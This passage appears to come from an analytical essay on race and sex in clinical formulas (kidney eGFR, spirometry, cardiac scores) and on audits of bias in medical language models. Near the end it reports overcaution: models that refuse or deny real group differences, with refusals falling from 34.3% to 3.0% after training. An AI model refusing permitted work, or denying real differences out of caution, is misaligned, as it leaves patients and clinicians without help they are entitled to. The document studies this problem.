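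Coots and colleagues valued finding a case at 70 times the cost of screening, so screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%. If a model that omits race and ethnicity puts an Asian patient's risk at 1% when it is really 2%, the patient misses a screening with an expected net benefit of 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 times its cost, or $40 if screening costs $100. Most patients lose nothing, however, because 84% of Asian patients and at least 93% of patients in the other groups got the same recommendation from a model that included race and ethnicity. Using that model was worth about $1.50 per person on average. The average gain was nearly $8 for Asian patients and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic patients.

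Coots and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in other diseases. Including race left the recommendation unchanged for 98% of people for heart disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer. Adding race to the heart disease model produced a gain equivalent to treating two more true cases per 10,000 people with no added harm, compared with a total benefit of 388 per 10,000 for the model without race. People whose recommendation did change gained little because they were close to the treatment threshold, where the benefits and harms of treatment nearly cancel out.

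Rationing can make race much more valuable as a predictor. A statin is worthwhile above a risk of 7.5%, so a patient at 8% loses very little by missing it. If a shortage limited the drug to people above 12%, a patient wrongly placed just below that line would lose about nine times as much. Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then give Black patients a gain of about 80 per 10,000. Transplant organs are also scarce, which is one reason the kidney formula became so contentious.

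These estimates assume that the models that include race are accurate. If doctors look for a disease more often in one group, that group will have more recorded cases without being sicker, and a model that uses race could make the error worse. The definition of relevance uses the probability of disease, which records only estimate.

The economist Charles Manski draws a stronger conclusion from the same theory. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), he argues that removing race lowers patients' well-being whenever it changes the best decision. Critics of race adjustment have asked for a plausible causal mechanism before a formula may use race, but Manski replies that a doctor doesn't need to know an illness's cause to predict it. The definition of relevance doesn't require a known cause for prediction either, though the cause may still matter to fairness.

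### Averages and stereotypes

A common objection is that group averages treat individuals as stereotypes. Each person either has the variant or does not, so nobody in group A has a 5.9% risk in the sense that matters to them. A doctor who declines to test a carrier in group B because of the group's average has based that decision on other people's genes.

If this is an objection to averages in general, it also rules out risk estimates based on blood pressure, which are averages over people who share the patient's reading but differ in countless other ways. A doctor who refused to use averages would have almost no basis for decisions. Any reason to treat race differently from blood pressure must therefore be something other than the use of averages.

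One objection to using race is that racial categories are often coarse, as the HLA-B\*15:02 figures show for "Asian". Coarseness varies, though, and even a coarse category can improve some decisions, as it did for diabetes. Another objection is that using race may do harm beyond the decision itself. Coots and colleagues mention the risks of encouraging belief in biological determinism, stigmatizing people who are already marginalized and weakening trust in medicine. They conclude that where the clinical gain is small, such reasons may be enough to leave race out. Manski thinks it would be a serious mistake to let offense at the use of race stop efforts to improve predictions. But he concedes in *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) that nobody knows how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities, so there is no figure to weigh against the measured clinical gain.

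People also hold on to a stereotype when they have better evidence. The definition of relevance rules that out, because a system has to stop using the group once the gene result makes it uninformative. But the definition doesn't help a patient whose doctors never look for the better evidence. A hospital that never bought the gene test could give further tests to group A and pass over group B for years, and each decision would be correct given what the hospital knew. Of every thousand members of group B, twenty would be carriers and ten of those would have the disease, but none of them would get the further tests.

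## The dispute over race in clinical formulas

For more than twenty years, American kidney doctors relied on a cheap blood test whose meaning seemed to depend on the patient's race, so experts included race in the formula for interpreting it. Other experts later took race out. Race adjustment is the hardest case for the idea of medical relevance because specialists added it deliberately, explained why, and still disagree about whether it was right.

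### A multiplier for Black patients

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter, in milliliters per minute for a body of standard size. A GFR that stays below 60 for three months means chronic kidney disease. International guidelines advise doctors to refer patients to a specialist when their GFR is below 30 and to put them on the transplant waiting list when it is 20 or less.

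Measuring GFR directly is cumbersome because it requires giving the patient a marker substance and tracking how fast it leaves the body. Laboratories instead estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes almost entirely from muscle. Failing kidneys clear less creatinine, so the level in the blood rises. But a muscular person also has more creatinine than a slight person whose kidneys work equally well.

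The developers of the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, which became a standard formula, had direct GFR measurements for 8,254 people, nearly a third of them Black. At the same GFR, age and sex, the Black participants had more creatinine on average. The developers corrected for this with a multiplier. For a man with a creatinine level above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black

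where eGFR means estimated GFR. A 60-year-old white man with a creatinine level of 3.46 gets an estimate of about 18 and can start collecting time on the American transplant list. A Black man with the same age and creatinine gets 20.9 and can't.

The equation treats the same creatinine level as weaker evidence of kidney disease in a Black patient, but it doesn't assume that Black people have healthier kidneys. If the adjustment is correct, race meets the definition of medical relevance, because it changes the probable GFR given the rest of the record.

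### Whether race stood for anything real

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, collected race-adjusted tools from cardiology, obstetrics, cancer care and other fields. They argue that race is an unreliable proxy for genetic difference, that developers often cannot explain the differences they adjust for, and that many adjustments may direct care away from minority patients. For example, a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a cesarean gives Black and Hispanic women a lower chance. The study behind it found that marital status and insurance type also predicted success, but the developers included only race and ethnicity and left those two out.

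They object that the kidney formula's higher estimate of kidney function may delay specialist care or a transplant for Black patients, who already have higher rates of kidney failure. They also doubt the usual explanation, that Black people have more muscle on average. They argue that as long as the cause of the creatinine difference is uncertain, doctors should prefer practices that may reduce inequities over those that may worsen them. This argument is about which mistakes to risk, so it could justify dropping the multiplier even if the multiplier made the estimates more accurate.

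Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the multiplier. He points out that the developers derived it from measured GFR, so it does not depend on any theory about muscle. He also thinks the muscle theory is better supported than critics allow. In a national survey, Black Americans had 11% more muscle mass on average than white Americans. In a small French study that measured muscle with CT scans, muscle accounted for almost all of the creatinine difference between Black and white participants.

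Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, genetic ancestry, and estimating kidney function in CKD*, studied 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease. Leaving race out made estimates of kidney function less accurate for Black participants, and adding measures of body composition and urinary creatinine did not fix this. Genetic ancestry and race worked equally well. The race multiplier therefore carried information about these patients that nobody has fully explained.

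Without an explanation, it is hard to know where else the multiplier applies. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* tested it on 266 Black patients in the United Kingdom. The 2009 equation overestimated their GFR by a median of 20 with the multiplier and by 7 without it. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* includes an African study of 494 people, in which the equation overestimated GFR by about 13 with the multiplier and was right on average without it.

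Williams attributes such results to differences in body size. Black Americans, for example, average 58.6 kilograms of fat-free mass, compared with 47.5 in Ghana. This explanation may well be right, but it weakens the case for using "Black" as an input. If it is right, "Black" stood for the typical build of Black Americans, and a laboratory cannot tell from a race field whether a patient has that build.

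### The equation without race

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. Some hospitals had already deleted the multiplier, which gave Black patients the estimate everyone else already received. The new equation instead comes from refitting the same data without race, so it averages over both groups. It gives both 60-year-old men an estimate of about 19, below the transplant limit.

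The developers compared the formulas with measured GFR in 4,050 other people, 579 of them Black. In this table, a plus sign means that the formula made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Formula | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
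| 2009, multiplier deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

These results give each side some support. Unlike the old creatinine equation, the new one is within 30% of the true value about equally often in both groups. But the gap between the groups' median errors grew from 3.2 to 7.6, because the new equation's estimates are too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else. The new equation would pass any swap test because it doesn't use race, but its errors still differ systematically by race.

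The equal accuracy may not hold elsewhere either. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled several studies and found that estimates from creatinine equations were within 30% of measured GFR for 82.6% of Black participants and 87.2% of other participants.

The table is also a poor guide to the transplant decision, which depends on accuracy near 20, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30. Hsu and colleagues' participants all had chronic kidney disease, and the median estimate for the Black participants was too low by 1.1 when the formula included race and by 4.0 when it did not. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied 1,658 Black adults with the disease and found that their estimates fell below 20 sooner without the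 multiplier. They also found that the common formulas matched measured GFR poorly, so the earlier date was not necessarily correct.

An overestimate of kidney function can hide disease and delay a transplant. An underestimate can lead to a false diagnosis or rule out a drug that is unsafe for people with failing kidneys. Williams cites a projection that the new equation would newly diagnose 434,000 Black adults and move another 584,000 to a more severe stage. It would also remove the diagnosis from 5.51 million non-Black adults and move 4.59 million to a milder stage. He objects that the equation helps the first group by harming the second. Since the old equation was nearly unbiased for non-Black patients, he is probably right that some of those who would lose the diagnosis do have the disease.

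Measuring cystatin C could resolve much of this dispute. The kidneys also filter this protein, and its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does. When Hsu and colleagues estimated GFR from cystatin C without race or ancestry, the median error for Black participants was 0.3, and 41% of the estimates were within 10% of the measured value, compared with 42% for creatinine with race. Once a cystatin C result is available, race adds almost nothing to the estimate, much as group membership added nothing after the gene test. But the test is less common than creatinine, so many patients' records lack it.

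The change is still spreading. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organizations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions. A language model trained on older textbooks may still apply the multiplier.

### Giving back waiting time

The old formula continued to affect Black candidates after laboratories dropped it, because a patient's time on the kidney list helps determine who gets the next organ. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, prohibited race-based estimates for its purposes in July 2022. According to *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025), it then required every kidney program, from January 2023, to search its list for candidates who had lost waiting time. To be eligible, a candidate must be registered as Black or African American and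 have a documented estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race adjustment (OPTN, 2025), so the Black man with an estimate of 20.9 would qualify.

HealthDay (2026) summarizes a study by Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 transplant candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 people had been credited with extra waiting time, a median of 1.7 years. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, then declined slowly. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly at first, then declined at the same pace.

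According to a commentary quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black* (2026), this suggests that the policy did not harm other groups. That is plausible, because the overall transplant rate rose during the study. But if the number of kidneys had been fixed, the gain for Black candidates would have meant only about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other candidates, and the study might have missed an effect that small.

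The remedy depends on recorded race. Programs do not assess a candidate registered as white for it, so a swap test would find a large effect. The reason is the same as in the cardiology visits example. The old formula had already affected the records, so two years on the list could mean a longer illness for a Black candidate than for a white one.

The policy assumes that the race-free estimate was right, but the results from Hsu and colleagues suggest that it was sometimes too low. Some patients who received time may therefore not have reached a GFR of 20 on the earlier date. One can still defend the policy by arguing that doctors should favor the error that reduces inequity.

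The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates received a correction. Khazanchi suggests that some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals lacked the resources to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation and Access* reports that 109 of 274 patients at one center received extra time, while 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results. Patients who had seen few doctors before their kidneys failed would find it especially hard to prove a delay.

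### Lungs and the meaning of normal

Researchers can check a kidney formula against measured GFR, but they can't check a lung formula the same way because it defines what counts as normal. In spirometry, a patient blows into a device that measures how much air comes out and how fast. Software compares the result with the value expected for a healthy nonsmoker of the same age, height and sex. The reference values published in 2012 also used race, and the expected air volumes were generally lower for Black patients.

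*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) found differences in lung volume between racial groups in two large samples of people without lung disease, even after adjusting for age and sex. It also proposes a method for finding the individual traits that race stands in for. But a difference among people without symptoms doesn't show that the smaller volume is harmless. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* describes childhood exposure to pollution and poor nutrition as more plausible causes than innate difference. If that is right, comparing Black patients only with one another treats the damage from these causes as normal.

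Researchers can at least test which lung function reference values better predict illness. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reviews studies in which race-adjusted values did not improve predictions of clinical events or of complications after surgery. In *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea and Quantitative Chest*, race-adjusted values also did no better at explaining breathlessness or abnormalities on CT scans. The evidence that race is relevant is therefore weaker for lung function than for creatinine. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral values.

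The change reclassifies many people. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied both sets of values to 8,431 Black and white people. The share whose results suggested restriction, meaning lungs that hold too little air, rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black people and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among white people.

Whether a patient gains from a switch to race-neutral values depends on what the result is used for. Suppose a Black woman blows out 2.4 liters of air. That is 83% of normal if her race-specific value is 2.9 liters, and 75% if the race-neutral value is 3.2. An insurer that pays disability benefits below 80% would now accept her claim. A fire department with the same limit would now turn her down for a job, and a surgeon might decide that she could not safely lose part of a lung to a cancer operation. If the old limit predicted well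 who could fight fires or survive the operation, the fire department and the surgeon should check that it still does with the new values before applying it to her.

### Risk scores for the heart

The same problem arises with scores for the heart. Vyas and colleagues criticize a heart failure score that adds three points for any patient who is not Black. Black patients therefore appear to be at lower risk, and hospitals that reserve resources for high-risk patients may give them less. They also criticize a surgical calculator that estimates the risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation at 0.492% for a white patient and 0.586% for a Black one, because the higher estimate might lead a surgeon to decide against operating. The two criticisms are consistent because a high score brings more care in the first case and less in the second. Knowing whether an adjustment raises or lowers a score is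 therefore not enough to tell whom it harms.

In the older calculator for statins, a higher score leads to treatment. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* explains that the calculator gives Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which may lead doctors to prescribe them statins disproportionately. Removing race could take a useful drug away from some Black patients if the higher estimates were accurate, or spare some a drug they did not need if the estimates were too high.

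The American Heart Association introduced race-free equations, called PREVENT, in 2023. They add kidney function to the usual risk factors and can include a measure of neighborhood deprivation. Coots and colleagues found that race changed the statin recommendation for only about 2% of people, so leaving it out probably makes little difference to the accuracy of those recommendations. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that have stopped using race-based tools.

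### When race corrects for poor data

Defenders of race adjustment argue that race can make up for gaps in some groups' medical records, and this argument does not depend on biology.

In *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used data on 77,836 American adults to predict colorectal cancer. Having a close relative with the disease raises a person's risk, but reported family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions for them and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could increase their access to screening.

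A simple example shows how this works. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 white patients and 200 of 1,000 Black patients have an affected relative, and that the risk of cancer is 4% with such a relative and 1% without. The white patients' records list every affected relative, but the Black patients' records list only half. Of the 900 Black patients with no family history on record, 100 really have one, so the average risk among the 900 is

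(100 × 4% + 800 × 1%) / 900 = 1.33%

White patients with no family history on record have a 1% risk. A model without race gives a risk of 1.18% to every patient without a recorded family history, Black or white. If doctors offer screening to patients whose estimated risk is above 1.25%, that model excludes all 900 Black patients, whereas a model with race includes them.

Race is therefore medically relevant here. Vyas and colleagues' point that race is a poor proxy for genes does not apply, because the two groups have the same risk of cancer and race is used only to judge how far to trust an empty entry. Correcting by race is still imprecise, since the hospital has to screen 800 people at ordinary risk to reach the 100 with an unrecorded relative.

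Better family histories would be more useful than race, but a patient may not know that a grandfather had cancer if no doctor ever diagnosed it. A hospital that improves its records also has to refit the formula. Otherwise, the race term will keep adding risk for relatives who are now in the record, and a Black patient with no family history of the disease will get an estimate of 1.33% when the true risk is 1%.

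## Telling a justified effect from an unjustified one

A swap test can show that a patient's sex or race changed a clinical AI system's output, but it can't show whether the change was justified. The definition of medical relevance settles some cases, such as ordering a gene test before prescribing carbamazepine. It is harder to apply when an attribute affects a decision for both a good reason and a bad one.

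### Two routes from sex to a scan

Suppose a system decides which emergency patients with abdominal pain to refer for a CT scan. A woman may be pregnant, and doctors try not to expose a fetus to radiation, so they often start with ultrasound. The system may also have learned from old records to blame women's pain on anxiety. Both of these lead to fewer CT referrals for women, but only possible pregnancy is a medical reason for that.

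```
        ┌──> possible pregnancy (allowed) ───────────┐
 sex ───┤                                            ├──> CT referral
        └──> pain blamed on anxiety (not allowed) ───┘
```

Counterfactual fairness with respect to sex would forbid both effects, while path-specific fairness forbids only those that travel along routes someone has judged unfair. Kilbertus and colleagues proposed an early version of path-specific fairness in 2017. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, and they object to any route from the attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through such a variable. In the CT example, possible pregnancy is a resolving variable and blaming anxiety is not.

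Later work used this idea to correct models. In 2018, Nabi and Shpitser measured the attribute's average effect along the unfair routes and proposed fitting the model to the data as closely as possible while keeping that effect within a small chosen range. In Chiappa's 2019 version, which applies to individuals, a decision about a woman is fair if it would have been the same had her sex been changed to male along the unfair route only. A system corrected in this way would still take her possible pregnancy into account, but it would be no more likely to attribute her pain to anxiety than it would a man's.

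### Splitting a 20-point gap

Suppose the system refers 70% of men and 50% of women for the scan. It never refers patients who may be pregnant, who make up 20% of the women. For everyone else, it first lists the likely causes of the pain, then refers 30% of patients with anxiety first on the list and 80% of the rest. Anxiety comes first for 20% of the men and 35% of the remaining women, although it is equally often the true cause in both groups.

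To split the gap, an analyst calculates what the referral rate would be if only one of the two routes were active.

| Possible pregnancy as common as in | Anxiety listed first as often as in | Referral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 70% |
| Women | Men | 56% |
| Men | Women | 62.5% |
| Women | Women | 50% |

Changing only the pregnancy rate lowers referrals from 70% to 56%, so 14 points of the gap are justified. Changing the anxiety rate as well lowers them to 50%, so the other 6 points are unjustified. If the hospital removed the stereotype, the system would refer 6 more women in every hundred.

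Changing the anxiety rate first would give a different split, with 7.5 points unjustified and 12.5 justified. The splits differ because a woman can't lose a referral to the stereotype if possible pregnancy has already ruled it out. Anyone reporting such a split therefore has to state which comparison they made.

The split also depends on the diagram being complete. Ovarian problems can cause abdominal pain too, and they often show up better on ultrasound. If the system takes this into account, there is a third, justified route from sex to the referral. An analyst who left out this route could attribute its effect to the stereotype.

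The calculation also assumes that nothing else affects both the anxiety label and the referral. In real records, patients with milder pain might be labeled anxious more often and also need fewer scans. Some of the label's apparent effect would then be due to milder pain. Another assumption is that possible pregnancy does not make the system more likely to list anxiety. If it did, one route would run through both variables, and someone would have to decide whether that route was fair.

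The hardest assumption to check is that the anxiety route is entirely unfair. If anxiety caused this kind of pain more often in women with records like these, listing it first more often for women would be partly justified. Separating the true rate from the stereotype would require good follow-up data on what was wrong with each patient. Recorded diagnoses would not be enough, because doctors who believed the stereotype might have stopped looking once they settled on anxiety.

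A hospital can avoid some of these assumptions by experimenting on the system. It can write pairs of records, one for a man and one for a woman, with identical symptoms, and include a negative pregnancy test in each woman's record. In the example, the system would still refer men 7.5 points more often, so possible pregnancy could not explain the whole gap. The experiment wouldn't show whether the rest came from the stereotype or from a sensible concern about the ovaries. To find out, the hospital could add a normal pelvic ultrasound to the women's records and repeat the experiment.

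### Asking raters whether the answers should differ

Most audits of language models do not use causal diagrams, so they need another way to decide which differences count as bias. One way is to ask people, as Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) did for Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google, in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. They released EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. Two of the sets contain pairs of questions that differ in the patient's identity or in other context, such as location.

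For each pair, raters first said whether the ideal answers should differ. They then compared the model's answers and judged whether together they showed bias. The order matters because different answers may be a fault in one pair and matching answers a fault in another. Pfohl and colleagues wanted the same ideal answer for two questions about estimating kidney function that differed only in the patient's race. If two questions about a feverish patient differ in the country, the most likely diagnosis may differ too.

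The raters were eleven physicians and nine health equity experts, whose fields included epidemiology and social work. Five of the equity experts also had medical training. Three raters from each group judged each of 102 pairs written by hand. The physicians reported bias in 12.7% of their ratings (95% confidence interval 9.2% to 16.0%) and the equity experts in 18.3% (14.1% to 22.9%). The intervals overlap, so the two groups may not differ.

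Agreement within each group was weak. Pfohl and colleagues measured it in two ways, and on both scales 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Question | Physicians, Randolph's kappa | Physicians, Krippendorff's alpha | Equity experts, Randolph's kappa | Equity experts, Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the ideal answers differ? | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 | −0.07 |
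| Do the answers show bias? | 0.50 | −0.11 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

The two measures differ because alpha adjusts for how often raters choose each answer. If nearly everyone says "no bias" nearly every time, two raters will often agree by chance, and that agreement raises alpha only a little. Even on the measure that scores agreement higher, the equity experts agreed only slightly on whether the ideal answers should differ.

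Pfohl and colleagues say that low agreement is expected when people with different backgrounds make complex judgments, and that it does not necessarily mean the ratings are poor. This is a fair defense of the judgments about bias, but it is less convincing for the question about ideal answers, which is often a question of medical fact. If raters cannot agree on that question, their ratings cannot reliably separate justified from unjustified effects.

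Raters can also believe a false claim in a model's answer or fail to notice it. One Med-PaLM 2 answer included the claim that Black people have thicker skin, a false belief that Hoffman and colleagues found among medical trainees. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked that answer as biased. Most raters also reported no bias in answers that recommended kidney calculators with a race term.

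The amount of bias found can depend heavily on who rates the answers. For a separate set of single questions, Pfohl and colleagues also recruited members of the public as raters. By majority vote, physicians found bias in 1.7% of the answers, equity experts in 8.0% and the public in 21.0%. Within the public group, people aged 18 to 24 reported bias in 68% of their ratings and people over 65 in 22%. Some of the public may have noticed problems that the physicians missed, while others may have marked medical statements as biased because they couldn't judge them.

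A rater can correctly say that the ideal answers differ without specifying how they should differ. Suppose a system orders the carbamazepine gene test for the white patient and skips it for the Han Chinese patient. The ideal answers under the American label do differ, and so do the system's, but in the wrong direction. A better questionnaire would have raters write down the ideal answer for each patient before they saw the system's.

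### Removing the hard questions

Researchers can avoid these judgments by testing only on questions where the attribute should make no difference. Xiao and colleagues filtered exam questions this way for AMQA, which they later renamed FairMedQA, using fixed rules and the language model GPT-4o. If the filter works, any change in the system's answer is unjustified, so a computer can score the test without human raters.

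The exclusion rule still allows some questions about diseases that are more common in one group. Lupus, an immune disease, is much more common in women. But an exam question about it can stay in the test if the rash, joint pain and antibody results it describes make lupus the best answer for either sex, because the patient's sex then doesn't change the right choice.

The rule still discards useful questions. Xiao and colleagues used every remaining question to test race, sex and income, so each question had to suit all three. A question about an ovarian cyst can't have a male version, but it could have shown whether a system treats rich and poor women differently. More importantly, a system that always ignores sex, even where it matters, can get a perfect score.

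The test may also add relevant information by accident. Xiao and colleagues had language models write background descriptions intended to trigger bias and insert them into the cases, rather than simply changing a word such as "male" to "female". A description of poverty might mention crowded housing or missed appointments, which can affect the likelihood of an infection or the safety of a treatment plan. Four reviewers, two of them with more than five years of medical training, checked that the descriptions did not change the clinical reasoning. The claim that every difference is unjustified depends on how well they checked.

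### Listing defensible differences in advance

Bellibatlu and colleagues released testing software called FairMedAgent with their study of how often systems change their answers at random. It comes with a list of pairs of attributes and tasks for which a demographic difference may have a good clinical reason. Audits include these pairs, but if a system's answers differ in the listed direction, the audit describes the difference without counting it as evidence of bias.

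Each exemption applies in one direction only. For patients who speak little English, the list permits earlier follow-up and more referrals, but not later follow-up. Bellibatlu and colleagues rejected two-way exemptions because they would excuse the disparities the audit is supposed to find.

The list does not exempt insurance in decisions about pain relief or urgency, or stigmatizing language about any group. It also leaves out age, because hospitals sometimes underestimate how urgently older patients need care and sometimes treat them too aggressively at the end of life. Exempting age differences in either direction would hide one of these harms. But without an age exemption, an audit could count a justified difference as bias, such as ordering a heart scan for a 75-year-old but not for a 25-year-old.

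Bellibatlu and colleagues fixed the list in June 2026, before they ran their tests. This is an advantage because a developer who sees the results first can usually think of a medical reason for them. Others can also read the list and object to particular entries. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues wrote all the entries themselves, and clinicians have not confirmed them.

The list of permitted directions also doesn't limit the size of a difference. Earlier follow-up is sensible for a patient who may have misunderstood the discharge instructions. But the list would still exempt the difference if a system told every patient who needed an interpreter to return the next morning, however minor the complaint. That would waste their time, and the system might be doing it because of a stereotype.

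Another check in FairMedAgent's design, a set of acceptable actions for each case, could help with this. If two painkillers were both reasonable, an audit could distinguish a system that chose between them by race from one that gave a patient a plainly wrong drug. Bellibatlu and colleagues have not used this check yet because it needs independent clinical review. So far, one geriatrician has looked at four draft sets, two of them outside her specialty.

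A list for all of medicine would be enormous, but software might help to write it. *Enabling Scalable Evaluation of Bias Patterns in Medical LLMs* (2024) generates test cases automatically. It handles outcomes that do depend on the attribute by using medical knowledge graphs, which are databases of links between diseases, symptoms and patient characteristics. But a database built from the medical literature will contain some of the literature's mistakes. For example, one compiled in 2015 would probably have listed race as relevant to kidney function.

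### Can models draw the line themselves?

No list will cover every question that patients and doctors ask, so a language model often has to judge whether a patient's demographics are relevant. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that fairness research has mostly taught models to avoid making distinctions between groups. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do perfectly well on 32 of them while ignoring group differences.

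Eight new test sets each contain 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question is about a shop that bans headwear for its staff. Under American law, the shop may refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap but must accommodate a hijab.

Their first measure, difference awareness, uses only the questions on which the groups should be treated differently:

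DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

A is the number of questions where the model picks the correct group, B the number where it picks the other group, and C the number where it answers that there is no difference. Random guessing scores about a third, and a model that never distinguishes between groups scores zero.

A model could score high on this measure by always distinguishing between groups. The second measure, contextual awareness, therefore checks whether a model distinguishes between groups only when it should. Wang and colleagues compare it to precision, which here means how often the model is right when it makes a distinction. A model that picked a group on every question, and the correct one whenever there was one, would have perfect difference awareness, but half of its distinctions would be wrong.

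Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that common methods of reducing bias can backfire. For example, telling a model to avoid bias can make it deny a factual difference. They also found that greater general ability did not by itself make models good at recognizing differences. A hospital that told its system to disregard race and sex might therefore remove some justified effects along with some unjustified ones.

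The evidence for that worry in medicine is indirect, because none of the eight sets is medical. Four cover facts about religion, occupations, American law and asylum claims. The other four cover value judgments, such as which stereotype is more harmful or who should avoid wearing a Lakota war bonnet to a costume party. A model that avoids distinguishing between groups in a question about costumes might still recommend a different scan for a pregnant patient. Some of the value judgments are also disputable, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept.

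Training can improve these judgments, at least in small models. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether answering a question correctly requires recognizing a difference between groups. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, was right 39.0% of the time before training and 68.8% after. Its accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6% on questions where the groups should be treated the same, but barely changed, from 65.9% to 65.2%, on questions where they should be treated differently.

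In this test, the untrained model mostly made the mistake of reporting differences where there were none, whereas Pan and colleagues describe safety-tuned models as blind to group differences. Part of the improvement came from the format of the answers. Before training, 26.8% of the outputs were refusals or too vague to classify, and these counted as errors. After training, every output contained a clear yes or no.

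In training, a larger model received the correct answers and wrote explanations for them, and the small model learned to imitate these explanations. Its decisions improved, but some of its reasoning got worse. For example, it correctly learned that a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic when hiring a director of religious education, but it added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues call this "harm drift" and found it in 435 of 1,624 explanations. A clinical system could make the same mistake by ordering the right test for a patient but giving a false racial theory as the reason.

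They then had the larger model write safer explanations for those cases and trained the small model on them, which reduced the number of harmful explanations to 119. But they measured this reduction on the same test questions that the safer explanations were written for, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem would occur with new questions. The gain in accuracy is more trustworthy, because nearly all of it came before this last stage.

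The result most relevant to medicine comes from 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education. The share of responses that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. The share of appropriate responses rose by at least 32 percentage points in each field. This suggests that the skill carries over to medical questions, though the set is small. Pan and colleagues say that healthcare use would require separate validation and human oversight.

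Spoken conversation makes the problem harder, because a voice suggests the speaker's age and sex even if the speaker mentions neither. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models that take speech as input. Some questions were health questions whose answers depended on the speaker's sex. After an explicit instruction to adapt to the speaker, the models had to choose the answer that matched the voice. Most could tell men's voices from women's but often failed to adapt their answers.

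When Ambilduke and colleagues also gave the speaker's age or sex in writing, the models adapted better but stereotyped more, so simply adding or removing a demographic field would not separate the good effect from the bad one. Much of the stereotyping remained when a transcript replaced the recording, so it probably came from the underlying text model.

Ambilduke and colleagues count adaptation to age or sex as appropriate only when the user asks for it. This rule is reasonable for product recommendations, but it doesn't suit medicine. A woman who asks about pain low in her abdomen may not know that pregnancy could change the advice, so she has no reason to ask for an answer that accounts for her sex. A medical system also can't reliably infer anatomy from a voice. It would do better to ask a caller with this kind of pain whether they could be pregnant.

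### Who has to prove relevance

Often nobody knows whether an attribute is relevant. For example, an audit may find that a system refers fewer women for CT scans, and neither the hospital nor the developer may know how much of the gap has a medical reason. Someone then has to decide what the system should do until there is better evidence.

One answer is that the system should ignore the attribute until someone shows that it is relevant. Doctors have mistaken false beliefs about Black patients' skin and pain for medical knowledge, which is a strong reason for caution. Developers can also find the evidence more easily than patients, because they can run thousands of tests on the system, while a patient sees only one answer. If uncertainty counted in the developer's favor, a developer could avoid criticism by never looking for the cause of a gap.

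The opposite answer is that anyone who wants a system to ignore an informative attribute should show that this will not harm patients. Ignoring an attribute is also a decision that can do harm. In the study by Coots and colleagues, a diabetes model without race and ethnicity missed some Asian patients for whom screening was worthwhile. Manski rejects a rule that would require a known cause. Such a rule would have excluded the creatinine multiplier from the start, although the multiplier made estimates more accurate for many Black Americans.

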